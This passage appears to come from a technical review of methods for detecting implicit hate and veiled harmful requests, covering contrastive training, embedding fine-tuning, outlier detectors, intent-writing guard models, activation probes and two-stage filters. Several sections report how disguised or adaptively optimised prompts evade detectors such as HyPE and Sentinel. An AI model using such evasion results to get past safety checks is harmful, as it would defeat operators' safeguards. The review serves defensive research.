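Contrastive training can pair a post with its written implication. ImpCon, which Youngwook Kim, Shinwoo Park and Yo-Sub Han published in 2022, does this and also uses copies of the post with some words replaced by synonyms.

An invented triple shows the intended effect:

- **Post:** "Fifty desks were empty on Monday."
- **Implication:** "The company dismissed fifty people."
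- **Harmless lookalike:** "Fifty desks were delivered on Monday."

Suppose the post has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its implication and 0.8 with the lookalike before training. With these three texts alone and a temperature of 0.05, the contrastive loss is about 10, so training pulls the post towards the implication and pushes it away from the lookalike. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.0025.

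The implication also links the post to plainly worded messages. Suppose "They fired fifty people" has a cosine of 0.9 with the implication, an angle of 26 degrees. Before training, the post is 73 degrees from the implication, so it could be as much as 99 degrees from the direct message, a cosine of about −0.15. After training, the post is 37 degrees from the implication, so its cosine with the direct message must be at least 0.46. A filter trained to flag direct messages is then more likely to flag the indirect one.

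The lookalike is a hard negative. It guards against the side effect seen in the INLI experiment, where accuracy on neutral statements fell.

A deployed filter receives only the post, without an annotation stating what it implies. Retraining is therefore useful only if its effect carries over to posts that nobody has annotated, such as "Half the lockers were bare by Friday".

Masud, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2023), in *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection*, call ImpCon's improvement slight and propose working with groups of posts instead of single pairs. They first found that, in BERT's vectors for three corpora, implicit hate lies closer to harmless posts than explicit hate does, but only by 0.2% to 3% on average, depending on the corpus and the measure. Harmless lookalikes may still be a serious problem for individual posts.

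Their method, FiADD, divides each class into three clusters. For a post with vector $\mathbf{r}$ in an implicit cluster, it calculates

$$p = \frac{e^{-\|\mathbf{r}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2/2\sigma^2-\alpha} + e^{-\|\mathbf{r}-\tilde{\boldsymbol{\mu}}\|^2/2\sigma^2-\alpha}}{\sum_{o} e^{-\|\mathbf{r}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_o\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the centre of the post's own cluster, $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ is the centre of the written implications for that cluster, and the $\boldsymbol{\mu}_o$ are the centres of nearby clusters from other classes. The constant $\alpha$ sets a margin and $\sigma^2$ measures the spread of the vectors. Training raises $p$ by moving the post's vector closer to the first two centres and further from the others. Posts with a low $p$, which lie near a boundary, get more weight. The other half of the training objective is an ordinary classification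 loss.

FiADD changed the space as intended. Masud and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how separate the posts were from their implications. The score is near 0 when two groups are mixed and 1 when they are completely separate. On the Latent Hatred corpus, it was 0.13 after ordinary training and 0.01 after FiADD.

Classification improved much less. When BERT had to distinguish implicit hate, explicit hate and harmless posts, its F1 for implicit hate on that corpus rose from 55.8 to 57.6, based on the best of three training runs for each method. Averaged over the three runs, F1 rose from 54.9 to 55.4, and FiADD without the written implications did slightly better, at 55.8. On this evidence, most of the small gain came from the clustering and the extra weight on borderline posts.

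One possible reason is that Masud and colleagues froze BERT's layers and trained only the classifier and a small network that compresses BERT's 768-number vector to 128 numbers. This network can make an implication more prominent if the vector already contains some trace of it, but it cannot recover what BERT left out. FiADD also pushes implicit hate away from explicit hate, which is unnecessary for a filter that blocks both. Masud and colleagues suggest that this separation limited the benefit when they merged the two kinds into one class.

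### Fine-tuning larger embedding models

Cheremetiev and colleagues retrained whole embedding models and got larger gains. They added a small classifier to each of four models, then either trained only the classifier or trained the embedding model as well, which is called fine-tuning. The training data were posts from the Latent Hatred corpus labelled as implicit hate or not hate.

The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. None of the models used the other three datasets in this training.

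| Model (parameters) | Embedding model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (0.56 billion) | Frozen | 72.8 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| E5 | Fine-tuned | 79.6 | unclear | 58.9 | 71.3 |
| Stella (1.5 billion) | Frozen | 79.2 | 72.4 | 62.3 | 74.6 |
| Stella | Fine-tuned | 79.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| Jasper (2 billion) | Frozen | 78.3 | 72.0 | 62.1 | 74.9 |
| Jasper | Fine-tuned | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
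| NV-Embed (7 billion) | Frozen | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed | Fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| Best earlier method | | 80.6 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |

Cheremetiev and colleagues report a macro F1 of 72.6 on SBIC for the fine-tuned E5, the same as Stella's. That must be a mistake, because macro F1 with two classes can't exceed accuracy, and E5's accuracy was 67.9%.

The scores from frozen embeddings show that embeddings can hold implied meaning. The corpus contains few slurs, yet a small classifier on NV-Embed's unchanged vectors came within a point of the best earlier method. Fine-tuning added only 1.4 points, so much of the useful information was already in the vectors. Vocabulary explains part of the result, since word counts alone did fairly well on the same corpus, but a word-counting classifier would probably transfer poorly to ToxiGen's machine-written sentences.

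The smaller E5 gained more from fine-tuning, almost 7 points on its own corpus, but lost 3.5 points on DynaHate. It apparently learned features of the training corpus that did not carry over. The two abilities need separate tests, because an operator who looked only at the first column would think a fine-tuned E5 was nearly as good as NV-Embed.

Fine-tuning improved NV-Embed's accuracy more on unfamiliar datasets than on the corpus used for fine-tuning. On that corpus, accuracy hardly changed, because the model missed fewer hateful posts but raised more false alarms. In 1,000 posts, 293 of them hateful, the frozen version would miss about 91 and raise 73 false alarms, while the fine-tuned version would miss 60 and raise 101. An operator could get part of that change by lowering the frozen version's threshold. On the other three datasets, accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points, which trading missed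 posts for false alarms would not explain.

On ToxiGen, NV-Embed fine-tuned on Latent Hatred scored only 1.9 points lower than a version fine-tuned on ToxiGen itself (84.8 against 86.7). It scored 10 points lower on SBIC and 18 points lower on DynaHate than versions fine-tuned on those datasets.

The training corpus also matters. When Cheremetiev and colleagues trained the classifier on SBIC and tested it on Latent Hatred, frozen NV-Embed scored 63.6, below the 66.3 that an earlier method, ConPrompt, had reached with the same training and test datasets.

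The comparison with earlier methods does not isolate the effect of better training. Most of those methods use BERT or similar models, which are about a third the size of E5 and far smaller than NV-Embed. ImpCon with BERT scored 78.0 on Latent Hatred and 60.7 on SBIC. The gap between it and NV-Embed could come entirely from the models' size and prior training. Cheremetiev and colleagues used only the labels, not the written implications. Their results support fine-tuning a strong embedding model but do not show whether adding the implications would help further.

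The remaining errors fit both explanations for missed harm: a lack of background knowledge and reliance on topic. The fine-tuned NV-Embed missed posts that a reader can understand only by knowing what a particular political movement stands for. It tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to pass hateful tweets about the American far right. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels.

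Fine-tuning also makes deployment harder, because the new vectors no longer match those of the original model. An operator who also uses the original for search must run both versions. Model size affects deployment even more. On the same graphics card, E5 processed 1,225 posts a second, while NV-Embed processed 184 and used about five times as much memory.

### Class averages from models that already know about hate

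A model that has already learned to detect hate may not need repeated fine-tuning. *HatePrototypes* (2025) tests this with prototypes (class centroids). It reports that 50 examples per class are enough to build them, that they transfer between explicit and implicit hate, and that prototypes from one benchmark can replace those from another.

It makes sense that so few examples suffice. If the examples are independent, the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number. An average of 50 vectors therefore has about 14% of the random error of a single vector, and using 500 would only reduce that to about 4.5%.

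*HatePrototypes* takes its prototypes from language models already optimised for hate speech detection or safety moderation, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose embedding models. Fine-tuning may have moved the embeddings of hateful texts closer together, which would make their average meaningful.

Prototypes appeal to operators because new ones need no further training. A moderator could label 50 examples of a new kind of implicit hate, average their vectors and add the result to the filter. *HatePrototypes* also reports that prototypes can save computation on both implicit and explicit hate by letting the model stop at an earlier layer when the answer is clear. This finding is in some tension with the paper's premise that implicit hate needs the full depth of the model.

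### Learning what harmless prompts look like

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* proposes HyPE, a detector that screens prompts for image generators and image search. HyPE learns the region that harmless prompts occupy and flags anything outside it, so unlike all the methods so far, it doesn't need examples of the harm it is meant to catch.

HyPE places prompts in hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 31 in a flat plane and about 466 in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1. The extra room suits hierarchies, in which a few general ideas branch into many specific ones.

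The detector fixes the centre of the harmless region in advance and learns a single number, the radius $R$. Given the distances $d_i$ of $n$ harmless training prompts from the centre, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\, d_i - R)$$

The first term favours a small region and the second penalises harmless prompts that fall outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share of training prompts outside the region is $\nu R$, where $R$ is the region's radius. With the paper's setting of $\nu = 0.0325$, a radius of 1 would leave 3.25% of those prompts outside.

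Only this last step relies on harmless prompts alone. HyPE takes its text encoder from a model that other researchers had trained on matched safe and unsafe examples, so the encoder already separates the two. The paper compares HyPE with five other detectors, and two of the test sets contain prompts that programs had altered to hide their content. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each detector caught.

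| Detector | Ordinary harmful prompts | Disguised, first set | Disguised, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98% | 67% | 93% |
| NSFW-Classifier | 80% | 65% | 99% |
| GuardT2I | 77% | 71% | 10% |
| Latent Guard | 52% | 18% | 80% |
| DiffGuard | 36% | 40% | 97% |
| Detoxify | 26% | 7% | 56% |

Latent Guard, the competing method most similar to an embedding filter, missed 82% of the first disguised set. NSFW-Classifier did about as well as HyPE on both disguised sets, but it flagged 39% of ordinary image captions, compared with 1% for HyPE.

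HyPE was less precise on another collection of 182 matched pairs, where it caught 93% of the harmful prompts but also flagged about 44% of their harmless counterparts, for a precision of 68%. It also missed a third of the 340 harmful prompts in the I2P* set. The 98% score is probably too optimistic for other traffic, because it comes from the dataset that supplied HyPE's harmless training prompts.

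The disguised prompts often contain garbled text rather than euphemisms. HyPE's lead on one dataset in the earlier paraphrase test is more relevant, although that test measured deliberate evasion. In a further test, the attacker knew HyPE's encoder and boundary, and HyPE's recall fell from 99% to 12% as the attacker gave more weight to evasion. The paper argues that these prompts lost most of their harmful content, but it supports this with examples, not human ratings of the whole set.

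It is also unclear how much hyperbolic geometry contributes. The paper tests the same approach with ordinary vectors from CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, and reports a precision of 8%, a recall of 96% and an F1 of 66%. Those figures are inconsistent, but a precision of about 50% would fit the F1 and would mean that the CLIP version flagged almost everything. CLIP had not been trained on the same safe and unsafe examples, so a fair test would give that training both to an encoder that uses ordinary vectors and to a hyperbolic one.

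Outlier detection seems poorly suited to euphemism. An indirect message often uses ordinary words in an ordinary sentence, so its vector may well lie inside the harmless region. Innocent messages may also fall outside that region because they are strange.

### Requests, labels and new codes

Apart from HyPE's image prompts, the retraining data in these studies concern hate speech, which reads differently from a veiled request for dangerous help. Researchers could write implications for requests too, but they would be harder to get right. The Latent Hatred tweets come from hate groups and their followers, so a hostile reading is often correct. But most people who ask a chatbot how long someone can go without sleep are curious, ill or working nights. If annotators wrote a sinister implication for that question, training would move the embeddings of many innocent questions closer to those of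 harmful requests.

Differences in labeling also limit what transfer scores can show. In these experiments, the hateful class in Latent Hatred contains only implicit hate, while in SBIC it contains any post that annotators rated offensive enough. ToxiGen's labels combine human and machine scores. A classifier that reproduced one corpus's labels perfectly would still appear to make errors on another. The format of the posts also complicates the comparison. ElSherief and colleagues note that 31% of SBIC's posts are questions that lead up to a mean joke, a pattern a model can learn without understanding the joke.

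Teaching a model new coded words requires new examples, and annotators can write down what a post implies only if they understand it. They may label a tweet with an unfamiliar coded word as harmless, which would teach the model to ignore the word. Once someone has worked out the code, annotation can be quick. The two annotators for FiADD wrote about 1,200 implied statements for two further corpora, working through roughly 250 posts a day.

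So few examples may not be enough, however. After FiADD training, BERT's F1 for implicit hate was 21 on a corpus with 798 such posts and 9 on one with 404, compared with 58 on Latent Hatred, which had 7,100. Part of the difference arises because implicit posts made up only 6% and 1.5% of the first two corpora, and rare classes tend to have lower precision, but a newly coined code will also be rare at first.

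## Adding intent, context and the model's answer to the decision

Even a retrained embedding model gives the filter only one vector for the words the user typed. If those words only hint at the harm, the filter may need more input, such as a plainer version of the request, a statement of what the user wants, or the chatbot's answer. Each addition can recover some of the missing meaning, but it also adds delay, uses more computing power or reduces privacy.

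### Restating the request in plain words

A language model can reduce a long request to one sentence, which the filter then classifies. Suppose someone asks for a chapter in which a manager walks through an office, admires the plants and dismisses fifty people. The summary might be "A manager dismisses fifty people". Because it omits the unrelated details, pooling dilutes the dismissals less, and the vector should lie closer to stored examples about dismissals.

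Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024), in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested summarising prompts for image generators before classifying them. A language model had wrapped all the inappropriate prompts, and about half of the appropriate ones, in a harmless-looking story. The researchers report that summarising raised F1 by 31%, by which they mean percentage points, with GPT-4o as the classifier. When GPT-4o also wrote the summaries, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

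The test set was small. The reported recall figures fit 24 harmful prompts among 235, and with the reported precision they give these counts:

| Classifier | Text it classified | Harmful prompts caught (of 24) | False alarms (of 211) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 23 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | Summary by a small model | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Summary by GPT-4o | 19 | 4 |
| Small trained classifier | Original | 22 | 1 |
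| Small trained classifier | Summary by a small model | 24 | 1 |
| Small trained classifier | Summary by GPT-4o | 24 | 3 |

GPT-4o's large gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. After summarisation, it missed five harmful prompts instead of one. The small trained classifier, which is closer to an embedding filter, caught only two more harmful prompts with summaries.

This approach depends on the summariser. Cooper and colleagues gave GPT-4o two examples of wrapped prompts and told it to make its summaries resemble the original, unwrapped prompts. An operator facing a new kind of disguise has no such examples. A summariser can also drop or soften the harmful detail, as GPT-4o-mini did when it paraphrased offensive sentences, and the filter then receives only the softened version.

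Summaries seem best suited to finding harm that is stated openly but buried in a long text. A summary of a euphemistic message may well keep the euphemism ("The firm let fifty people go"), and a summariser that doesn't know a group's code will repeat it, for example by reporting that fifty people "got a window seat".

The operator can limit the damage from a bad summary by classifying both the original message and the summary, and flagging the message if either scores above the threshold. This catches everything that classifying the original alone would catch. But if each classification has a false alarm rate of 2%, the combined rate can be as high as 4%. The filter also has to run a second, generative model on every message, which removes much of its speed advantage.

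### Writing out the intent

Unlike a summary, which restates the text's content, a statement of intent describes what the user is trying to get. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained guard models to write such a statement before giving a verdict. To select difficult examples, they ran three small classifiers over a large set of prompts and kept the prompts with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then wrote one sentence on the intent behind each prompt and judged whether it was harmful. Their instructions were to describe the goal and ignore any framing around it. The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

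The researchers used AIMS in four ways:

- In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the human intent statement and the label.
- In preference learning, the model also sees bad alternatives that it wrote itself. Some are intents that led it to the wrong label, and others misdescribe the user's goal although the label is right.
- In distillation, a smaller model learns from explanations that a larger model wrote with the correct label, and sometimes the human intent, in front of it.
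- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, an intent and a label, and a reward determines which outputs training encourages.

The reward multiplies four scores:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{label}} \times R_{\text{length}} \times R_{\text{intent}}$$

A wrong label makes the whole reward zero. Another language model sets the intent score by comparing the model's account of the user's intent with the human version, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a decent one and 0.1 for a bad one. So an output with the right label, format and length gets a reward of only 0.1 if it badly misstates what the user wants. This discourages the model from reaching the right label for the wrong reason.

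Ferrao and colleagues tested the models on five sets of prompts. Three are related to the training data or to the data used to choose the best version of each model, so the last column averages only the other two, XSTest and OpenAI's moderation set.

| Model | F1, all five sets | F1, two unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 0.749 | 0.833 |
| Same, supervised training | 0.792 | 0.818 |
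| Same, preference learning on wrong labels | 0.812 | 0.825 |
| Same, reinforcement learning, label reward | 0.818 | 0.851 |
| Same, reinforcement learning, label and intent reward | 0.836 | 0.884 |
| Gemma 3 12B, distillation with human intents | 0.822 | 0.864 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B (guard model) | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5.4, no further training | 0.815 | 0.856 |

Reinforcement learning with the intent reward did best on both measures, which is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model and fewer than 1,300 prompts. The simpler methods, supervised training and preference learning, look weaker, and both left Llama slightly worse than before on the two unrelated sets. The preference-learning result is the best of ten runs, chosen on validation data. The ten runs averaged 0.795 on all five sets, barely above supervised training.

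Some of the improvement comes from better labels rather than the intents. The students disagreed with the original dataset's label on 27.5% of the prompts. In a distillation experiment on the same prompts, average F1 was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels and 0.822 with their intents added, so relabelling accounts for half of the gain. However, in supervised training of Llama, adding one sentence of intent to the output had a large effect, raising validation F1 from 0.668 to 0.750.

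The intent a model writes for a prompt can also repeat the prompt's cover story. When the supervised model missed a harmful prompt, its intent often contained words from the cover story, such as "hypothetical" or "educational", and left out the harmful part. Preference learning often corrected this. Even a correct intent doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. When a prompt asked whether the model was allowed to explain illegal activities, the supervised model and the reinforcement-trained model wrote almost the same intent, but the supervised model labelled the question harmful and the reinforcement-trained model labelled it safe.

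For about 70% of the supervised model's errors, at least one of the other methods gave the correct answer. This figure is generous because it combines three models and ignores any new errors they made. Some of the remaining cases can't be settled from the text. In one prompt, a self-described civil engineer asks how to destroy a huge old structure. The prompt is labeled harmful, but every model treated it as a question about demolition, which it may be. The students agreed only moderately on what was harmful (kappa = 0.55).

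These classifiers are guard models, so they replace an embedding filter rather than repair it. An operator could keep the filter and have it embed the written intent along with the request, but Ferrao and colleagues did not test this. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) applies the idea by training the chatbot itself to work out the intent before it answers.

### Reading the chatbot's own activations

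A probe can classify a request using vectors the chatbot already computes while reading it, so it doesn't need another language model. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a network of 12.6 million parameters to classify the last token's vector from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B as harmful or harmless. The probe's F1 score was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. It ran in under a millisecond.

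The 99% figure is the least relevant of the three to indirect language because Khatri and colleagues used only the plainly worded prompts from WildJailbreak, which also contains disguised ones. On the other two datasets, the probe missed 18.6% of the harmful examples. The researchers did not test reworded or disguised prompts, and they used only one language model. They conclude that flat boundaries can separate harmful from harmless activations, but the experiment does not test that claim because their six-layer network can also learn curved boundaries.

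How well a probe detects reworded harmful prompts can depend on which layer it reads. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of several language models and reworded harmful prompts in various ways. No layer's probe detected every rewording. In Qwen3-4B, for example, probes on the early layers were good at detecting harmful prompts with a fictional opening, but probes on the last few layers missed most of them.

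Their detector, Sentinel, therefore combines several layers. It first discards layers whose probes separate harmful and harmless prompts poorly. It then measures how strongly each remaining layer's probe responds to each kind of rewording, and drops any layer whose probe responds too similarly to that of a layer already chosen.

Suppose three layers have average scores of $(0.9, 0.9, 0.3)$, $(0.9, 0.8, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.5, 0.9)$ on three kinds of rewording. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so Sentinel would keep only one of them. The first and third have a similarity of 0.75, and the third layer detects the third kind of rewording, which the first often misses. In the real models, this procedure left five to eight layers, and a small classifier takes their concatenated vectors as input.

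Sentinel takes about 50 milliseconds and averaged between 90.5% and 93.7% accuracy on four datasets, depending on the language model, compared with 58.3% for Llama Guard 3. When Liu and colleagues framed harmful prompts misleadingly, the chatbots refused 41% less often, but probes on the middle layers performed only 6% worse. The activations can evidently retain signs of harm that no longer affect the answer. The researchers add that this does not mean the model understands malicious intent.

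The training data were very narrow, consisting of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes. On the most varied of the four datasets, which includes tweets and other harmful text, accuracy was about 84%, no better than that of an ordinary text classifier for explicit content. Some of the other scores don't measure false alarms. On a benchmark of 5,000 deliberately disguised requests, the reported accuracy of 91% appears to be just the share that Sentinel flagged. A detector could reach 100% on this measure by flagging every message.

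Deliberate evasion also remains a problem. Liu and colleagues optimised prompts against the detector with full knowledge of how it worked. A one-layer version failed every time, and the full version failed up to 58% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of more than 94% accuracy under such conditions.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that internal features related to harm often track the particular word that activates them. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that probes can respond to wording rather than harm.

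A probe still has two advantages over an embedding filter for detecting indirect language. Its vector comes from a much larger network, which is more likely to recognise an established euphemism. It also doesn't have to average the token vectors. Liu and colleagues found that averaging diluted the signal, so they used only the last token's vector, which draws on the whole request through attention. But the operator needs access to the chatbot's activations, and a company that rents a chatbot through an online service usually gets only its text.

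### Using earlier messages

Earlier messages may provide the evidence missing from a message such as "See you after school". Suppose that 10% of such messages are threats, as in the earlier example, and that a quarrel precedes 60% of the threats but only 5% of the friendly messages. Among 1,000 such messages, 60 threats and 45 friendly messages would follow a quarrel. Knowing about the quarrel therefore raises the probability of a threat from 10% to $60/105$, or about 57%.

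An embedding filter could embed the whole conversation as one text, but a single vector represents a long exchange on several subjects poorly. Embedding each message separately avoids that problem, and a classifier can then compare the latest message with the earlier ones. The operator would also have to keep conversations it might otherwise delete.

A probe gets some context without extra processing, because the chatbot reads the earlier messages anyway. Without further training, Sentinel was 97.0% accurate at separating ordinary conversations from conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. However, the ordinary and harmful conversations came from different datasets, so a detector could succeed by recognising the style of each, a weakness shared by Reflex-Guard's test.

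### Reading the answer

A user can hint at what they want, but a useful answer usually has to state it explicitly. The question "Why were fifty desks empty on Monday?" doesn't mention dismissal, but the reply may be "The company dismissed fifty people on Friday". To help with a veiled request, a chatbot has to settle on one meaning, and its answer generally contains the names, steps or claims that the request left out.

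A chatbot's misunderstanding can also protect the user. If it processes "window seat" literally and misses the coded meaning, dismissal, it will write about trains. That answer is harmless even though the request was coded, so a filter on answers should let it through.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* measured how much the model's answer adds to the decision. The researchers collected about 6,000 prompts, had seven chatbots answer each one, and used a language model to label an answer harmful if it went along with a malicious request. Two people checked 1,050 answers, and both agreed with the language model's label on 90% of them. The test set has 6,998 prompt-answer pairs, of which about 249 (3.56%) are harmful.

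The researchers trained five classifiers on prompts with their answers, then tested each with and without the answer. They compared the results by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier stays as it catches more of the harm. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.036 here, the share of pairs that are harmful.

Llama Guard 3 was the best classifier when the model's answer was included, with an AUPRC of 0.885, but it scored only 0.052 without the answer. This drop makes prompts look less informative than they are, because Llama Guard 3 had learned to rely on answers and was then tested without them. The other four classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 on prompts alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with answers. The researchers did not train any classifier on prompts alone, and they say that one trained that way might do better.

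Comparing the best classifier in each condition is fairer to prompts without answers. In that condition, LAYA, a smaller classifier, had the highest AUPRC.

| | Harmful pairs caught (of 249) | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA, prompt only | 153 | 96 | 167 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompt and answer | 218 | 31 | 73 |

Including the model's answer in the decision cut both misses and false alarms by more than half. Changing a threshold usually reduces misses only by adding false alarms, so reducing both at once requires a better classifier or more information.

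Some of this advantage arises because the harm label depends on the chatbot's answer, and different chatbots often treated the same prompt differently. Of the 509 prompts that got a harmful answer from at least one chatbot, only 18 got one from all seven. A filter cannot predict these differences from the prompt without information about which chatbot will reply. The prompts were mostly direct requests, ordinary questions and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, so the study does not measure how well answers reveal euphemisms.

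An answer can be as indirect as the request. A chatbot may repeat a user's coded word in its reply, and a persuasive story can spread a hostile idea without stating it. A filter based on embedding similarity may also wrongly flag a refusal, because "I can't help you dismiss fifty people" has the same topic as an answer that helps. Kadadekar's results on paired answers suggest that a trained classifier would separate refusals from answers that help better than plain cosine similarity does, though far from perfectly.

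The filter can score an answer before it is complete. With the first 30% of each answer, the five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their final AUPRC, and four had most of the gain after 10%. A system could check the answer at several points while the chatbot is writing and stop it if the score gets too high. Users may already have seen some harmful text by then, unless the system holds back the opening until the first check. The researchers tested the classifiers on partial answers but did not build such a system, so they cannot say how much harmful text would reach users.

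### A fast filter followed by a slower reader

Guard models and intent-writing models take much more computing than an embedding filter, so an operator may want to use them only on suspicious messages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a two-stage design with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. A first stage that needs little computing scores each message, and a language model runs only on messages that score between the thresholds. A harm filter with this design passes messages that score below $\tau_1$ and blocks those that score above $\tau_2$.

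The costs of the possible mistakes suggest where to put the thresholds. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a false alarm $c_f$, as in the earlier "See you after school" example, passing a message with harm probability $p$ costs $p\,c_m$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,c_f$. If the second stage never errs, sending the message on costs only $c_r$, the price of one reading. That is the cheapest choice when

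$$\frac{c_r}{c_m} < p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_f}$$

With penalties of 500 for a miss, 50 for a false alarm and 1 for a reading, the second stage should read everything with a harm probability between 0.002 and 0.98. This rule depends on the first stage giving sensible probabilities. A veiled request whose vector lies among those of harmless requests may get a score of 0.001, which is below even this very cautious threshold, so it would pass without being read.

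Whatever the first stage clears, the second stage never reads. The recall of the whole system is therefore a product:

$$\text{recall} = \text{share of harm sent on} \times \text{share of that harm caught}$$

Suppose a service gets 100,000 messages a day. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, 800 of them direct and 200 indirect. For simplicity, no message scores high enough for the embedding filter to block it outright. The filter sends a guard model 95% of the direct harm (760 messages), 40% of the indirect harm (80) and 5% of the harmless messages (4,950). The guard model then catches 95% of the direct harm it receives and 90% of the indirect harm.

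The system catches 722 direct and 72 indirect harmful messages, or 79.4% of the total. It catches only 36% of the indirect ones, although the guard model flags 90% of those it receives. Even a perfect guard model would catch only 40%, because the first stage clears the other 60%. Improving the guard model therefore adds little for indirect language unless the first stage passes on more of it.

Lowering $\tau_1$ catches more harm but increases false alarms and the average delay. In the middle row below, the filter sends on 99% of the direct harm, 70% of the indirect harm and 20% of the harmless messages. In the last row, the guard model checks every message. The false-alarm figures assume that the guard model wrongly flags 10% of the 4,950 most suspicious harmless messages, 2% of the next 14,850 and 1% of the rest. The average delay assumes 10 milliseconds for the filter and 400 for the guard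 model.

| Design | Messages the guard model reads | All harm caught | Indirect harm caught | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict first stage | 5,790 | 79.4% | 36% | 495 | 33 ms |
| Lenient first stage | 20,732 | 87.8% | 63% | 792 | 93 ms |
| Guard model alone | 100,000 | 94.0% | 90% | 1,584 | 400 ms |

The first stage saves time and also reduces false alarms, because it clears most harmless messages before the guard model can flag them by mistake. With a strict first stage, 62% of the alarms are correct, compared with 37% for the guard model alone. An operator who cares mainly about direct harm might reasonably accept the first row, but one worried about veiled threats should not.

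The example probably overstates the guard model's performance, because it assumes that the model does equally well on the indirect messages that the filter cleared, which may be harder for any reader. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers. In its two-stage version, the second stage averages the logits of the probe and a small classifier, so each can offset the other's mistakes. If the probe gives a harmful message a logit of −1 and the classifier gives it +3, the average is +1, which still counts as harmful at a threshold of 0. But this works only for messages that reach the second stage, because the classifier never scores a message that the probe has already cleared.

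*Constitutional Classifiers++* can also reduce that risk because its classifiers evaluate the request and the chatbot's answer together. A veiled request that looks harmless at first may become suspicious once the answer begins. If an embedding filter reads only requests, the operator needs a separate check on answers to catch such a request at that point.

The operator also needs to check what the first stage is clearing, for example by sending a random sample of the cleared messages to the guard model. In the strict design, the filter clears 94,210 messages a day, of which 160 are harmful. A 1% sample would contain only one or two of those, so the operator would need a larger sample or weeks of sampling to get a useful estimate. The guard model would also flag about eleven harmless messages in each day's sample, so people would have to review what it flags.

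### False alarms, delay and privacy

A classifier that reads only the prompt can block many requests that the chatbot would have handled safely. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, about half of the prompts had a malicious label, but at least 93% of the answers to them were safe. Four of the five trained classifiers had a precision of 46% to 49% when they read just the prompt, so more than half of the exchanges they would block were safe.

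The 93% overstates how much help users would lose, because the researchers count a refusal as a safe answer. If the filter blocks a request that the chatbot would have refused anyway, the user loses little, except perhaps an explanation or a safer suggestion. The user loses more when the filter blocks an innocent question that the chatbot would have answered. The supervised model in *Paved with True Intents* made 252 errors on real user conversations, and 52% were false alarms, often because of a single alarming word.

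How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its systems at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. At that rate, a service with 100,000 ordinary messages a day would refuse about 100. A first stage that only sends flagged messages on for further checking can have a far higher false-alarm rate, since most users would notice only a short delay.

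The delay from external guard models varies widely. Khatri and colleagues cite measurements from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. They add up the time for a chatbot with a separate filter on each side as

$$L = T_{\text{prompt filter}} + T_{\text{chatbot}} + T_{\text{answer filter}} + 2\,T_{\text{network}}$$

If each filter takes 100 milliseconds, the chatbot 300 and each network trip 20, the user waits 540 milliseconds instead of 300. A probe that runs alongside the chatbot adds almost no delay. An operator can also start the chatbot while the prompt filter is still working and hold back the answer until the filter finishes. In the example, this removes the prompt filter's 100 milliseconds from the user's wait, but wastes some computing when the filter blocks the request. The same approach would remove Reflex-Guard's delay of about 55 milliseconds per message.

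Some published speeds are averages over many prompts processed at once, not the delay a single user would experience. Ferrao and colleagues report 25 milliseconds per prompt for their best model, but they measured this by processing all the test prompts together on one graphics card. The model generates about 194 tokens per prompt, which would take almost two seconds for a single user at an assumed 100 tokens a second. Their supervised model generates only 18 tokens, so it suits live use better, although it is less accurate.

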